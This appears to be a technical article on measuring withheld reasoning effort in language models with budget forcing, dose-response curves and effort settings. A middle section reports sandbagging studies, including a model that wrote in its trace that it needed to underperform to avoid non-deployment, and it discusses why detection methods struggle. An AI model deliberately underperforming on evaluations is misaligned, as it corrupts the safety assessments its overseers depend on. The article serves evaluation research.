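# Measuring withheld effort in language models with budget forcing and dose-response curves

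## Effort, capability and the reasoning budget

Budget forcing is an external control on how much a language model reasons before it answers. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) developed it in *s1* to improve an openly released model's answers to hard mathematics questions. Evaluators can also use it for measurement, by making a model stop early on one run and keep going on another, and recording its accuracy each time. The results show how much the model gains from further reasoning, and whether it would have done better by continuing when it stopped by itself. This interests people who test AI systems for dangerous abilities, because a model that does less than it could on a test gets a score that is too low.

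### How a reasoning model comes to a stop

In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka defines a reasoning model as a language model that outputs an intermediate text, working through the question step by step, before its final answer. That text is the reasoning trace. Raschka warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally, and the same caution applies to "thinking", the other common name for what happens in the trace.

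A model generates its reasoning trace and its answer in the same loop. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it, and runs the whole computation again on the longer sequence. A 200-token response therefore takes 200 separate passes (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). At some step the model generates an end-of-thinking marker, a special token or string that closes the trace, and whatever follows is the answer. An outsider can intervene at this point, and budget forcing does so by inserting the marker early or blocking it. The marker does not improve the model's reasoning, and Raschka expects that a model trained without one would do about as well on benchmarks.

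When people say that a model "decides" to stop reasoning, they mean that it picked the end-of-reasoning marker as its next token. Training set the probability of that pick. DeepSeek-R1, one of the first widely known reasoning models, was rewarded for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning between the markers, but not for the quality of the reasoning itself. Later developers penalized length. According to Raschka, Thinking Machines Lab penalized its Inkling model for every token during training, with a larger penalty when the system message asked for low effort.

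In *Settle*, Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to produce its end-of-thinking marker once its answer had stopped changing, while keeping its other predictions close to what they had been. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model then used 40% fewer tokens and lost half a percentage point of accuracy. Because the model could stop so much earlier with so little loss of accuracy, its original stopping point was probably not a careful estimate of how much reasoning each problem needed.

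Commercial systems also let the model decide how much to reason. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking* describes its Claude models as deciding on each request whether to think and how much. The user can choose an effort setting, from low to max, which influences the amount without fixing it. The only hard limit is a cap on total output, and a response that reaches the cap is cut off even if it is unfinished. A model's reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning it uses or is allowed to use. Researchers usually count it in tokens, and for agents (models that act through tools over many steps) also in turns.

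### Capability and effort

Capability is what a model can do under good conditions, with enough room to work and a clear question. Effort is how much of the available reasoning it uses. Hallie uses this distinction to advise programmers who get a bad result from Claude: "did it not try hard enough, or did it not know enough?" If the model skipped a file or never ran the tests, she recommends a higher effort setting. If it had everything it needed, clearly tried and still failed, she recommends a more capable model. Programmers can apply this rule because they can inspect the model's work, but a benchmark score doesn't show that work.

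In one trace that Muennighoff and colleagues print, their model, s1-32B, is asked how many times the letter r occurs in "raspberry". The model goes through the word letter by letter, counts two, and tries to stop. The researchers block the marker that would end its reasoning and append the word "Wait". The model then rechecks the word and finds three. If the run had ended at the first attempt to stop, the answer would have been marked wrong, just as it would be for a model that cannot count letters however long it reasons. A low score on a whole benchmark reflects many such wrong answers, so it fits low capability and low effort equally well.

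Psychologists and sports scientists have had this problem with people for much longer. Hack, Halperin and Wolff (2026), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Physical and Cognitive Effort*, report that researchers still have no agreed definition of effort. In one family of accounts they review, which is close to the usage here, the task and the person's capacity set the limits of performance, and effort shapes where performance falls within those limits. Their example is a cyclist who can hold 300 watts for an hour and needs 270 to win. The power she actually produces depends on her effort as well as her capacity. They note that this account requires knowing her true capacity, but learning and fatigue keep changing it.

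Language models are easier to study in this respect. A model's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same from run to run, so researchers can repeat a test a hundred times without fatigue or practice affecting the results. They can also measure the length of its reasoning by counting tokens, though the count gives little indication of how useful those tokens were. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) show a trace that reaches the correct answer after 500 tokens and then continues for another 452, so nearly half of the effort did not help reach the answer. "Effort" here does not imply that a model strains or feels anything.

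"Capability" also needs care. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) examines the concept philosophically. For measurement, it is enough to treat the best accuracy an evaluator gets from a model as a lower bound on its capability, since better tools or a better prompt might raise that accuracy.

### Setting the dose

Pharmacologists find out what a drug does by giving different doses to comparable groups of patients and plotting the response against the dose. The experimenter must set the dose, because if patients chose their own, the sickest might take the most and a useful drug would look harmful.

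When reasoning models choose how long to reason, it is hard to tell whether the length affects their accuracy. Huang and colleagues cite a finding by Shrivastava and others on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Among problems that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, the longer response was more likely to be wrong in 72% of cases. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since an attempt may run long because it has already gone wrong, and cutting it short would not fix it. In that case the pattern is a selection effect, in which average accuracy changes because the average covers different traces, even though no trace has changed its answer. The main defence against this effect is to set the reasoning budget from outside the model.

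In *LLM Complexity* (2026), the model writes a single trace of 16,000 tokens for each problem. The researchers cut that trace at a series of points from 1,000 tokens upwards and make the model answer from each partial version. Because every cut comes from the same trace, a difference between two points reflects the reasoning between them rather than random variation between separate runs. Plotting accuracy on a fixed set of tasks against the reasoning budget gives a dose-response curve. *DART* (2025) describes this curve as typically S-shaped, with accuracy flat while the reasoning is too short to help, then rising steeply, then levelling off once further tokens add almost nothing. The published illustration uses ten problems from MATH-500, so the evidence for this shape is preliminary.

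The effort gap is the difference in accuracy between two points on the dose-response curve, measured on the same tasks. The first point is the chosen budget, which is the amount of reasoning the model spends when nothing forces it to stop or continue. The second is the best budget, which is the tested budget at which the model's expected accuracy is highest. In experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, s1-32B solved 50.0% of the AIME 2024 problems when it stopped by itself and 56.7% when the researchers made it continue, a gap of 6.7 points, or two of the test's 30 problems.

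The best budget need not be the largest one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, at the high effort setting rather than at max. The best budget can even be smaller than the one the model chooses. Huang and colleagues gave 100 MATH-500 problems to a small model distilled from DeepSeek. Ordinary sampling got 84% of them right with about 3,100 thinking tokens per problem. A search that kept the lines of reasoning to which the model gave the highest average probability got 92% right with about 2,200. The search changed what the model wrote as well as where it stopped, so the eight-point difference is not strictly an effort gap, but it makes it hard to assume that a model left alone uses the right amount of reasoning. A gap can therefore appear because a model reasoned for too long. The model might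 have withheld reasoning only if the best budget is larger than the one it chose.

### Three meanings of "withheld"

Suppose an evaluator finds a gap of this kind, and it isn't due to chance in a small test. More reasoning would have helped, and the model did not do it. "Withheld" can still mean three different things.

The reasoning may have gone *unused* because the model's habit of when to stop doesn't suit the problem, much as a student might hand in an exam early without noticing the second page. In that case, stopping early isn't deliberate and gains the model nothing.

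The model may instead have *saved the reasoning budget for a reason*. Tokens cost money and take time, so developers train models to economise. Raschka describes how Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on simple problems with checkable answers. A correct response earned 1, an incorrect one earned 0, and any response that overran its token budget earned −1. Because overrunning was penalised more than answering incorrectly, a model that stops early is doing what its developer trained it to do. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) treats such behaviour as resource rationality, which means weighing the benefit of further reasoning against the resources it would use. In these cases the reason for saving comes primarily from the developer who set the penalty or the user who asked for low effort. The line between saved and unused reasoning is blurred, because a model trained to economise may keep doing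 so in a test where tokens carry no penalty and only accuracy counts. Whether to call that saving or waste is a matter of taste.

In the remaining case, the model *deliberately held back*. This category includes sandbagging, which is strategic underperformance on an evaluation by a model that could do better. Raemon, in *Sandbagging (AI)*, defines it more briefly as an AI system pretending to be less capable than it is. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) recounts two experiments. In the paper that brought the term into the field, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might reveal dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions it otherwise answered readily. This is a weak form of strategy because the model was obeying an instruction. The other experiment is closer to the behavior that causes concern. Researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics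 and let it know that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. Its score dropped, and it wrote in its trace that it needed to underperform.

A developer may also build the underperformance in, as Tice and Kreer (2024) observe in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, suggests that a model may underperform on its own initiative because showing a dangerous skill could bring closer scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from use. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses "sandbagging" more broadly, to include models that hold back on real work such as security review or alignment research.

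A model can sandbag without shortening its reasoning. It could find the right answer and still give a wrong one, and a larger reasoning budget would then recover none of the lost accuracy.

### Why evaluators care

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows how much a model's score can depend on its token budget. The researchers ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones. On several benchmarks, including the research-level mathematics of FrontierMath, scores kept rising well past the point where published evaluations normally stop, and newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets. The paper compares the usual practice to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. In that comparison the examiner sets the limit, but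 a model can also stop early by itself, in which case raising the limit does not help. If a model uses only fifty thousand of ten million available tokens, its score still reflects what it does with fifty thousand.

Why the model stopped reasoning hardly matters for an estimate of danger, because anyone who can force a larger budget can use a skill that appears only at that budget, whether the model left it unused, saved it or hid it. The reason does matter a great deal for deciding whether to trust the model. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* warns that underperformance in testing could lead to mistaken safety assessments and policy decisions, and a developer who finds a model hiding its skills has a far more serious problem than one whose model merely uses less reasoning than it could.

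Existing checks have trouble telling these cases apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging or refusal. The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 4.6* that such a check relies on the tested model putting its intention into words. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tries a different check on three small models, using a method clinicians apply when they suspect a patient of faking. Someone who knows nothing scores at chance on a multiple-choice test, so someone who scores well below chance must know the answers in order to avoid them. Cacioli told the models to underperform in four subjects, but accuracy did not fall below chance for any model in any subject.

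A dose-response curve can provide evidence of withheld effort even when a model hasn't confessed or scored suspiciously badly. A model that lacks a capability should gain little from more room to reason, so the curve can also help separate sandbagging from genuine incompetence, a distinction that *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) calls essential. But economy and bad stopping habits can affect the curve in the same way as concealment. When, if ever, does the effort gap show that a model withheld effort, and in which of the three senses?

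## Forcing a model to stop early or keep thinking

Whether a model shows an effort gap depends partly on how the evaluator forces its budget. Stopping the model's reasoning clumsily can lower accuracy at small budgets, and using badly chosen text to keep it thinking can lower accuracy at large ones, so the same model may show a gap under one method and none under another. Most methods in use are variations on the one in *s1*, which changes only a few tokens of the model's text and does not change its weights.

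### The procedure step by step

Muennighoff and colleagues let the evaluator set a maximum number of thinking tokens, a minimum, or both. When they wanted longer reasoning, they counted blocked stops rather than setting a minimum. In words, the procedure runs like this:

1. Choose a cap on thinking tokens and a number of stops to block. Give the model the question and let it begin its reasoning trace.
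2. Generate the next token and add one to the count of thinking tokens.
3. If the count has reached the cap, insert the end-of-thinking marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and let the model write its answer.
4. If the model has picked the end-of-thinking marker itself and some stops remain to block, throw the marker away, append "Wait" to the trace and return to step 2.
5. If the model has picked the marker and no stops remain to block, keep the marker and let the model answer.
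6. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Step 3 is forced truncation and step 4 is forced continuation. Once "Wait" is in the trace, the model continues from it as it would from any other word, and in a reasoning trace the most likely continuation is a check of the work so far.

In the "raspberry" trace, the model first miscounted because it left out one of the double r's when it spelled the word. After "Wait" was inserted, the model proposed re-reading the question and spelled the word in full, although "Wait" gave no hint about where the mistake was.

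Budget forcing improved s1-32B less on other benchmarks than on AIME 2024, where it added 6.7 points. Accuracy rose from 92.6% to 93.0% on MATH-500 and from 56.6% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Truncation alone produced some of these gains. With a cap of about 30,000 thinking tokens and no forced continuation, the model already scored 93.0% on MATH-500 and 57.6% on GPQA Diamond, because the cap made it give a best guess when it was stuck in an endless loop. An evaluator who compares an uncapped baseline with a capped and continued run will count answers recovered from loops as withheld reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the measured gap would be three points instead of two.

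The researchers blocked two, four and six of the model's attempts to stop, and the AIME curve had flattened by six. Blocking too many stops can also make the model repeat the same passage instead of reasoning further. To prevent this, the researchers suggest rotating through several words, penalizing tokens that have already appeared, or raising the temperature (the amount of randomness in picking tokens).

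### Control, scaling and performance

To compare ways of setting a budget, Muennighoff and colleagues run one benchmark several times with different amounts of reasoning. Let $A$ be the set of runs, $a$ the number of thinking tokens in a run, and $f(a)$ its accuracy. Control is the share of runs whose length falls within the limits that the evaluator set:

$$\text{Control} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathbb{1}(a_{\min} \le a \le a_{\max})$$

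The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. Scaling is the average slope between all pairs of runs:

$$\text{Scaling} = \frac{1}{\binom{|A|}{2}}\sum_{\substack{a,b \in A \\ b > a}} \frac{f(b)-f(a)}{b-a}$$

Suppose a model scores 30% with 2,000 tokens, 40% with 4,000 and 50% with 8,000. The three pairs have slopes of 5, 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points per thousand tokens, so scaling is about 3.6. A negative value means that accuracy tended to fall as the reasoning grew longer. Performance is simply the highest accuracy in any run:

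$$\text{Performance} = \max_{a \in A} f(a)$$

Performance estimates accuracy at the best budget. The other two metrics help an evaluator judge whether the tested budgets matched the intended ones and whether larger budgets helped.

On AIME 2024, budget forcing had 100% control, a scaling value of 15 and a performance of 56.7%. Stating a token limit in the prompt gave 40% control (two runs out of five), a scaling value of −24 and a performance of 40.0%. The model could not reliably count its own tokens, even after training. Limiting the number of steps instead, at about 100 tokens each, raised control to 60%, but the model wrote fewer, longer steps, so its total token count changed little. Simply asking the model to think for a short or a long time gave the highest scaling value, 25, but from only two runs, the better of which reached just 36.7%.

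The 100% control figure doesn't show that forced continuation reaches a target length. The researchers usually set only an upper limit, and a program that cuts the trace at that limit can hardly exceed it. Blocking two attempts to stop may add a line to one trace and several pages to another, so an evaluator has to record how many tokens each run used. Stating a budget in the prompt is not an easy solution, since *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) reports that models without training on stated budgets largely ignore them.

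*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) forces small models to produce an exact number of tokens before they choose bids in simulated auctions. The researchers block the end-of-sequence token, which ends a model's whole output, until the model has produced 64, 128, 256, 512 or 768 tokens. They then append a prompt for the answer and take the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model always picks its most probable next token, so each shorter trace is the beginning of the longer ones. But the researchers do not block the end-of-thinking marker, so a model may stop reasoning early and fill the remaining tokens with other text.

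### Choosing what to append

Blocking the marker and encouraging a model to continue are separate interventions, and the difference matters. Muennighoff and colleagues blocked two stops on every problem and varied the text they put in the marker's place. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Intervention | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stops blocked | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
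| Two blocked, nothing appended | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Two blocked, "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Two blocked, "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Two blocked, "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Appending "Wait" gave the best results, but it beat "Hmm" by only one AIME problem, which is too little to prefer it in general. The evidence against appending nothing is stronger. When the end-of-thinking marker was blocked and no word was added, the model solved 14 fewer problems on MATH-500 and five fewer on GPQA Diamond than when it was allowed to stop. It had already reached a conclusion and had to continue with the next most probable token. An evaluator who forced continuation this way would find that longer reasoning made the model worse, even though appending a single word turned the loss on GPQA Diamond into a gain.

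If the choice of word matters, a word picked by hand is unlikely to be the best one. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) trained a new token to replace it. They added the token to the vocabulary of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate its output. The token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, started as a copy of the embedding for "Wait". They then trained only this embedding by reinforcement learning, with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the answer in the right format.

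On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the distilled Llama model with eight billion parameters scored 78.4% without intervention, 84.9% with up to three uses of "Wait" and 93.8% with up to three uses of the learned token. On MATH-500, its scores under the same three conditions were 79.6%, 86.0% and 90.0%. On AIME, the benefits were mostly small. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters scored 46.1% without intervention, 47.2% with "Wait" and 46.8% with the learned token. These differences were within the margin of error, even with 64 answers sampled per problem. AIME traces were already long, which left less room below the cap of 9,216 tokens. An explicit instruction, "Critique your previous step and try again", generally did worse than the single word "Wait".

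Accuracy gained with a trained token may not all count towards the effort gap. One embedding can hold little new mathematics, so the token probably leads the model to use skills it already had. But the researchers trained that embedding on 40,000 mathematics problems, so some of the gain may come from practice at the kind of question in the test. It is cleaner to report the result with a fixed word as the effort gap and the result with a learned token as a separate, higher estimate of what the model can do.

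### When forced continuation fails to help

Results with "Wait" vary a great deal between studies, even on related models. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, blocking up to 100 stops, or an unlimited number in one condition. Average accuracy across five benchmarks was highest with at most two forced continuations. It was 6.9% higher than with ordinary generation for the smaller model and 9.0% higher for the larger. These are relative gains, so a model that scored 50% would rise to about 54%. Allowing more continuations gave lower average accuracy and repetitive text.

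*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports a worse result. The researchers cut each response at the first sign that the model was finishing, appended "Wait", and repeated this up to 20 times. Accuracy was almost always lower than in an ordinary run of up to 32,000 tokens. They conclude that the method does not suit R1-distilled models, because these models already check their own work and respond to the extra push by second-guessing sound answers. That conclusion is too broad, since Ringel and colleagues and Metel and colleagues got improvements from the same family with two or three continuations. The drop in accuracy probably comes from the number of continuations.

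The effect of forced continuation also depends on the model's size and the task. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), it barely changed the performance of a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters and could make one with 70 billion worse. *SkillFactory* (2025) let models use up to 4,096 tokens, then appended a phrase suited to each model and allowed up to 4,096 more. A model distilled from R1 improved from 7.1% to 11.8% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, while a model trained only by reinforcement learning dropped from 10.2% to 8.0% on a task about acronyms. The *SkillFactory* model had learned to start each new attempt with a tag, and inserting that tag sometimes broke a loop, so a continuation string can stop the looping that too many "Wait"s cause.

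Forcing models to keep thinking had almost no benefit in translation. In *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation*, Li, Ji and Tiedemann (2025) inserted "wait" once, when a model first tried to stop. They scored eight models with four quality measures at two budgets, and 55 of the 64 scores went down, although the traces got longer, often by 100 to 200 tokens. The researchers take these results to mean that a model's stopping point is a meaningful signal that it has deliberated enough. But when they gave models their own draft translations to revise, a thinking budget of 500 or 1,000 tokens helped most of the mid-sized ones. So these models could benefit from more reasoning on a translation, and they used it better when correcting a draft than when "wait" was inserted in the middle of a trace.

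Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics by reinforcement learning and ended every training attempt at 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 points when both had 4,000 tokens, but trailed it by 30.2 points when both could use 64,000. At the larger budget, the original used 27,000 tokens on average and the trained model only about 5,000. To test whether the trained model had just learned to stop too soon, the researchers forced it to continue by removing its answer and end-of-thinking marker and appending "Wait", up to four times. Its accuracy on AIME at the 64,000-token budget did not change.

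They infer that training compressed the model's reasoning and didn't just teach it to stop early. This may be right, but the test was weak because the forced continuations added only about 2,700 tokens, which left the trained model far short of the 27,000 that the original used. A stronger test would need to keep the model reasoning productively for another 20,000 tokens, and nobody has shown that "Wait" can do that.

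The failures may be partly caused by the buildup of forced text. Metel and colleagues tried a variant that keeps only the question, the first stretch of reasoning and the shortest of the later stretches in the model's working memory. The smaller model then settled at 13.7% above its ordinary accuracy after 100 or more continuations, about twice the best gain from plain "Wait". The same model could evidently benefit from far more reasoning than the standard procedure suggested.

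*Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, an ICLR 2026 blog post by Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul, tests whether budget forcing carries over to other model families, whether it works on models without reasoning training, and whether other words can replace "Wait". It reports both successes and failures. For measuring effort, a rise in accuracy is more informative than a flat result. If accuracy rises in a large enough test, the model could do better with more reasoning of that kind. If it stays flat, the model may have nothing left to gain, or the evaluator may have used the wrong word or repeated it too many times.

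### How truncation does harm of its own

The crudest way to limit reasoning is to end the output at the cap and grade whatever is there. A model that is still reasoning at that point scores zero because it hasn't given an answer, whatever it had worked out. Zavidnyi and colleagues measured the effect on the original Qwen3.5-4B. A 4,000-token cap cut off all of its AIME responses and 96% of its GPQA Diamond responses. They then kept the partial reasoning, inserted the end-of-thinking marker and a cue for the answer, and allowed a short space to write it. This raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME, 14.5 on LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems) and 56.2 on GPQA Diamond.

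The large improvement on GPQA Diamond is partly due to guessing. Each question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but had to answer would be right a quarter of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess is almost never right. When benchmarks differ like this, the low ends of their dose-response curves aren't comparable.

Inserting the marker doesn't guarantee that reasoning stops. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, let models finish their traces, then went back and cut each one at 10%, 30% and so on up to 90% of its length. They define accuracy after a cut as

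$$A_i(X) = \Pr[a' = a^* \mid X, i]$$

where $X$ is the position of the cut, $i$ the text inserted there, $a'$ the model's answer and $a^*$ the correct one. Accuracy generally rose as the cut came later. But after early cuts the models often carried on reasoning inside the answer, which could become up to ten times as long as usual. The researchers call this reasoning leakage. It corrupts the dose, because a run recorded at 30% of the trace may contain far more reasoning than that. The curve then looks too flat, and the evaluator underestimates how much the model depends on its reasoning.

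One remedy is to write the beginning of the answer for the model. Wu and colleagues compare a bare end-of-thinking marker with a marker followed by the opening of a formatted answer, such as the box that usually encloses a mathematical result. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) also limits the model to ten tokens after that opening, which leaves no room to resume reasoning. This method does not work for programming tasks, because the limit would cut off the program.

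An abrupt stop can also err in the other direction, if the model had nearly finished and needed a line or two to draw its work together. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that they had to warn the model before closing its trace. They inserted a statement that it had spent enough time and should formulate a final answer from what it already had. They had seen R1 write similar statements when a solution ran too long and then end the trace in an orderly way, so the wording was familiar to the model. They also divided each trace into episodes, the stretches between words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and cut only at the boundaries, which avoids stopping halfway through a calculation.

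Soft closure also limits how long a model thinks, but without adding a message. Li and colleagues' program counts thinking tokens as the model generates them. When the model has used about 95% of its budget, the program raises the probability of a new line and of the end-of-thinking marker, so the model tends to close its trace at a natural break. If the trace is still open at the limit, the program inserts a new line and then the marker. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the model has about 50 to finish its sentence.

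Asking a model to hurry is a different and riskier intervention. When Wu and colleagues told models to answer faster partway through a trace, some immediately abandoned their reasoning and gave a wrong answer. The researchers call this response panic, and it accounted for over 90% of the new errors under that instruction. An evaluator who used such a request to produce the short-reasoning end of a dose-response curve would measure the model's reaction to the request as well as the effect of less reasoning.

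Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Broken Chains* that a partial reasoning trace can be worse than none. On AIME, Gemini 3 Flash got 67% of problems right when told to answer without explicit reasoning, but 17% when allowed a trace limited to 10% of its usual tokens. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% without reasoning and 17% with a trace half its usual length. The researchers suggest that a broken-off trace leaves the model with undefined quantities and unfinished arguments, which it then completes wrongly. Grok 4.1 still got 83% at the 10% budget, so the effect isn't universal.

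Many of the failures in *Broken Chains* may be responses that ran out of tokens before they reached an answer, rather than cases where partial reasoning misled the model. *Broken Chains* describes limits on the number of tokens but no step that inserts an end-of-thinking marker or asks for an answer at the limit. Zavidnyi and colleagues largely repaired failures of this kind on GPQA Diamond. The researchers behind *Broken Chains* also set each limit relative to the usual length for that condition, so the runs with and without reasoning did not get equal numbers of tokens. To show that partial reasoning misleads a model, one would force an answer from the short trace and from an empty one, in the same format, and check whether the model still does better with the empty one.

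Truncation mostly hurts performance at budgets below the one the model chooses, so it can't by itself create a gap in which reasoning beyond that budget does better. But it can make the lower part of the curve too steep and hide a case in which the model would have done better by stopping sooner.

### Access and record-keeping

The choice of method often depends on the evaluator's access to the model. Truncation and "Wait" require only an interface that accepts a partly written trace and continues from it. The evaluator stops generation, edits the text and sends it back, as in *The Markovian Thinker*. Soft closure also requires control over token probabilities during generation. A learned token requires access to the weights for training and permission to enlarge the vocabulary, and Ringel and colleagues note that commercial interfaces may not allow this. Evaluators can use all of these methods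 with open-weight models.

Evaluators usually cannot force a closed model to stop early or keep thinking. Wu and colleagues could not run their main tests on closed models because the interfaces do not allow interruptions mid-reasoning. Instead, they had GPT-5.4-Mini write its thinking in a separate field of its answer. This text can be cut short, but it may not be the reasoning the model would normally do. Otherwise, evaluators can only use prompts and the developer's effort settings.

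A sensible first test on an open model uses a fixed cap with an inserted marker and a short answer prefix, along with one and then two forced continuations using at least two different words. The evaluator should save the full text of every run, because an accuracy score hides most of the ways forcing goes wrong. A looping trace uses up its budget without adding reasoning, so the evaluator should record it as a loop rather than a long attempt, and should label missing answers separately from wrong ones. The length of each answer in tokens is also worth recording, because a sudden increase after a cut is the clearest sign that the model has resumed reasoning in the answer.

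Some traces never produce an end-of-thinking marker, so there is nothing to block. Metel and colleagues stopped forcing in such cases and accepted the output. That is reasonable, but a run with a limit of 20 continuations may have had only three, so the record should include both the number allowed and the number that took place.

Answer format can even reverse a result. Ringel and colleagues first scored GSM8K with a program that accepted only answers in the prescribed box. On the smallest model, adding up to three "Wait"s appeared to lower accuracy from 66.0% to 62.9%. They had a second language model read the answers that the program could not parse. With those answers included, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 80.1%. Forced continuation helped the model solve more problems but also made it less likely to put the answer in a box.

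## Using effort settings when the reasoning cannot be edited

Evaluators usually cannot use budget forcing on a closed model, so they have to rely on the developer's effort setting. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) points out that the bill for each answer shows how much hidden reasoning the model did and what it cost, but evaluators have no access to the reasoning text.

Developers offer effort settings in different forms. According to *Exstill* (Wei, 2026), OpenAI's reasoning models take an effort level from none to max, and Google's Gemini takes a "thinking level". DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, takes a number such as 25 or 100. Some models give users less control. Claude Haiku 4.5 has no effort control, and when Moon tried to switch off Claude Fable 5's thinking, the interface returned an error. Claude Opus 4.7 does not accept a manual reasoning budget (Grayzel, 2026, *Cost-Effective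 Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*).

The settings also work in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) collects what developers have disclosed, which is sometimes incomplete. OpenAI trained its open-weight GPT-OSS models to follow an effort keyword in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. DeepSeek trained several specialist versions of DeepSeek-V4 with different length penalties, then distilled them into one model. Qwen3 has a budget that interrupts the reasoning, which is forced truncation implemented by the developer. In most of the other designs, the setting only changes how soon the model tends to stop, and the model still produces its own end-of-thinking marker.

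### The dose assigned and the dose delivered

With effort settings, the assigned dose is the setting the evaluator requests, and the delivered dose is the reasoning the model then does, usually counted in tokens. The two can differ, just as patients in a drug trial may not take everything they are prescribed. A trial that recorded only prescriptions could not distinguish a useless drug from one that nobody took, and an evaluation that records only the effort setting has the same problem.

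Calls at the same effort setting can use very different amounts of reasoning. Moon gave Claude Sonnet 5 the 30 problems of AIME 2026, five times each, with effort set to high. On one problem, the cheapest call cost $0.0006 and the most expensive cost $0.39, about 600 times as much. Only the most expensive call got the right answer. Moon picked this problem after seeing the results, so it shows that such a spread can happen but not how often. Across the whole test, nine of the 150 calls reported no reasoning tokens.

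Omitting the effort setting still assigns a dose, because the developer's default then applies. The default is medium for the three GPT-5.6 models and, according to Anthropic's documentation, high for Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Thinking can have a separate switch, and according to the same documentation, Opus 4.8 does not think unless the request turns thinking on. An evaluator who compares two models at their defaults may therefore be comparing medium effort with high, or thinking with no thinking.

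Moon also ran Sonnet 5 with the setting omitted, which should have been the same as requesting high effort. The explicit request cost about 15% more per call, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. Accuracy was nearly identical, at 139 correct answers out of 150 against 137. The explicit call always went first in the queue, so call order or a temporary change in the service may explain the extra cost. Recording the exact request is safer than assuming that two nominally equivalent requests produce the same dose.

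An evaluator needs to report both the assigned dose, which is the effort setting, and the delivered dose, which is the number of tokens the model used. The evaluator controls only the assigned dose, so each setting's average should cover every task. Grouping individual runs by the tokens they used would bring back the selection effect. The delivered dose shows whether changing the setting changed how much the model reasoned. A plot can show both doses by giving each setting one labelled point at its mean token count.

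Hidden reasoning still adds to the number of output tokens billed. In early runs at low effort, Sonnet 5 answered two problems from AIME 2025 with about ten output tokens each, too few to contain any reasoning. For the problems in the same positions in the 2026 contest, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens, although the visible reply was still just a short answer. Moon treats this as a sign that the model may have recalled the older answers. A test of remembered problems would give a flat dose-response curve, because the model would need no reasoning at any setting.

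### Checking that the setting did something

In psychology, a manipulation check tests whether a treatment changed what it was supposed to change. For effort settings, the check is whether the model reasoned more at the higher setting.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting clearly affects both output length and accuracy. Wei reports, from DeepSeek's figures, that raising the setting from 25 to 100 multiplied output tokens by about 2.5 across eight reasoning benchmarks and raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 76.3%. On AIME 2026, the average answer grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens.

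GPT-OSS gave a much weaker result in Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. They ran the models with 20 and 120 billion parameters at low, medium and high effort on six kinds of task, from short sums to judgements about causes. For each model and task, they divided the mean trace length at high effort by the mean at low:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{mean reasoning tokens at high}}{\text{mean reasoning tokens at low}}$$

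On arithmetic the ratio was about 1.0, so the models reasoned for about as long at every setting. The setting made more difference on tasks with longer traces, but trace length still varied much more between tasks than between settings. Accuracy hardly changed either. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts as an upper limit, and that training fixes how much reasoning each kind of problem receives.

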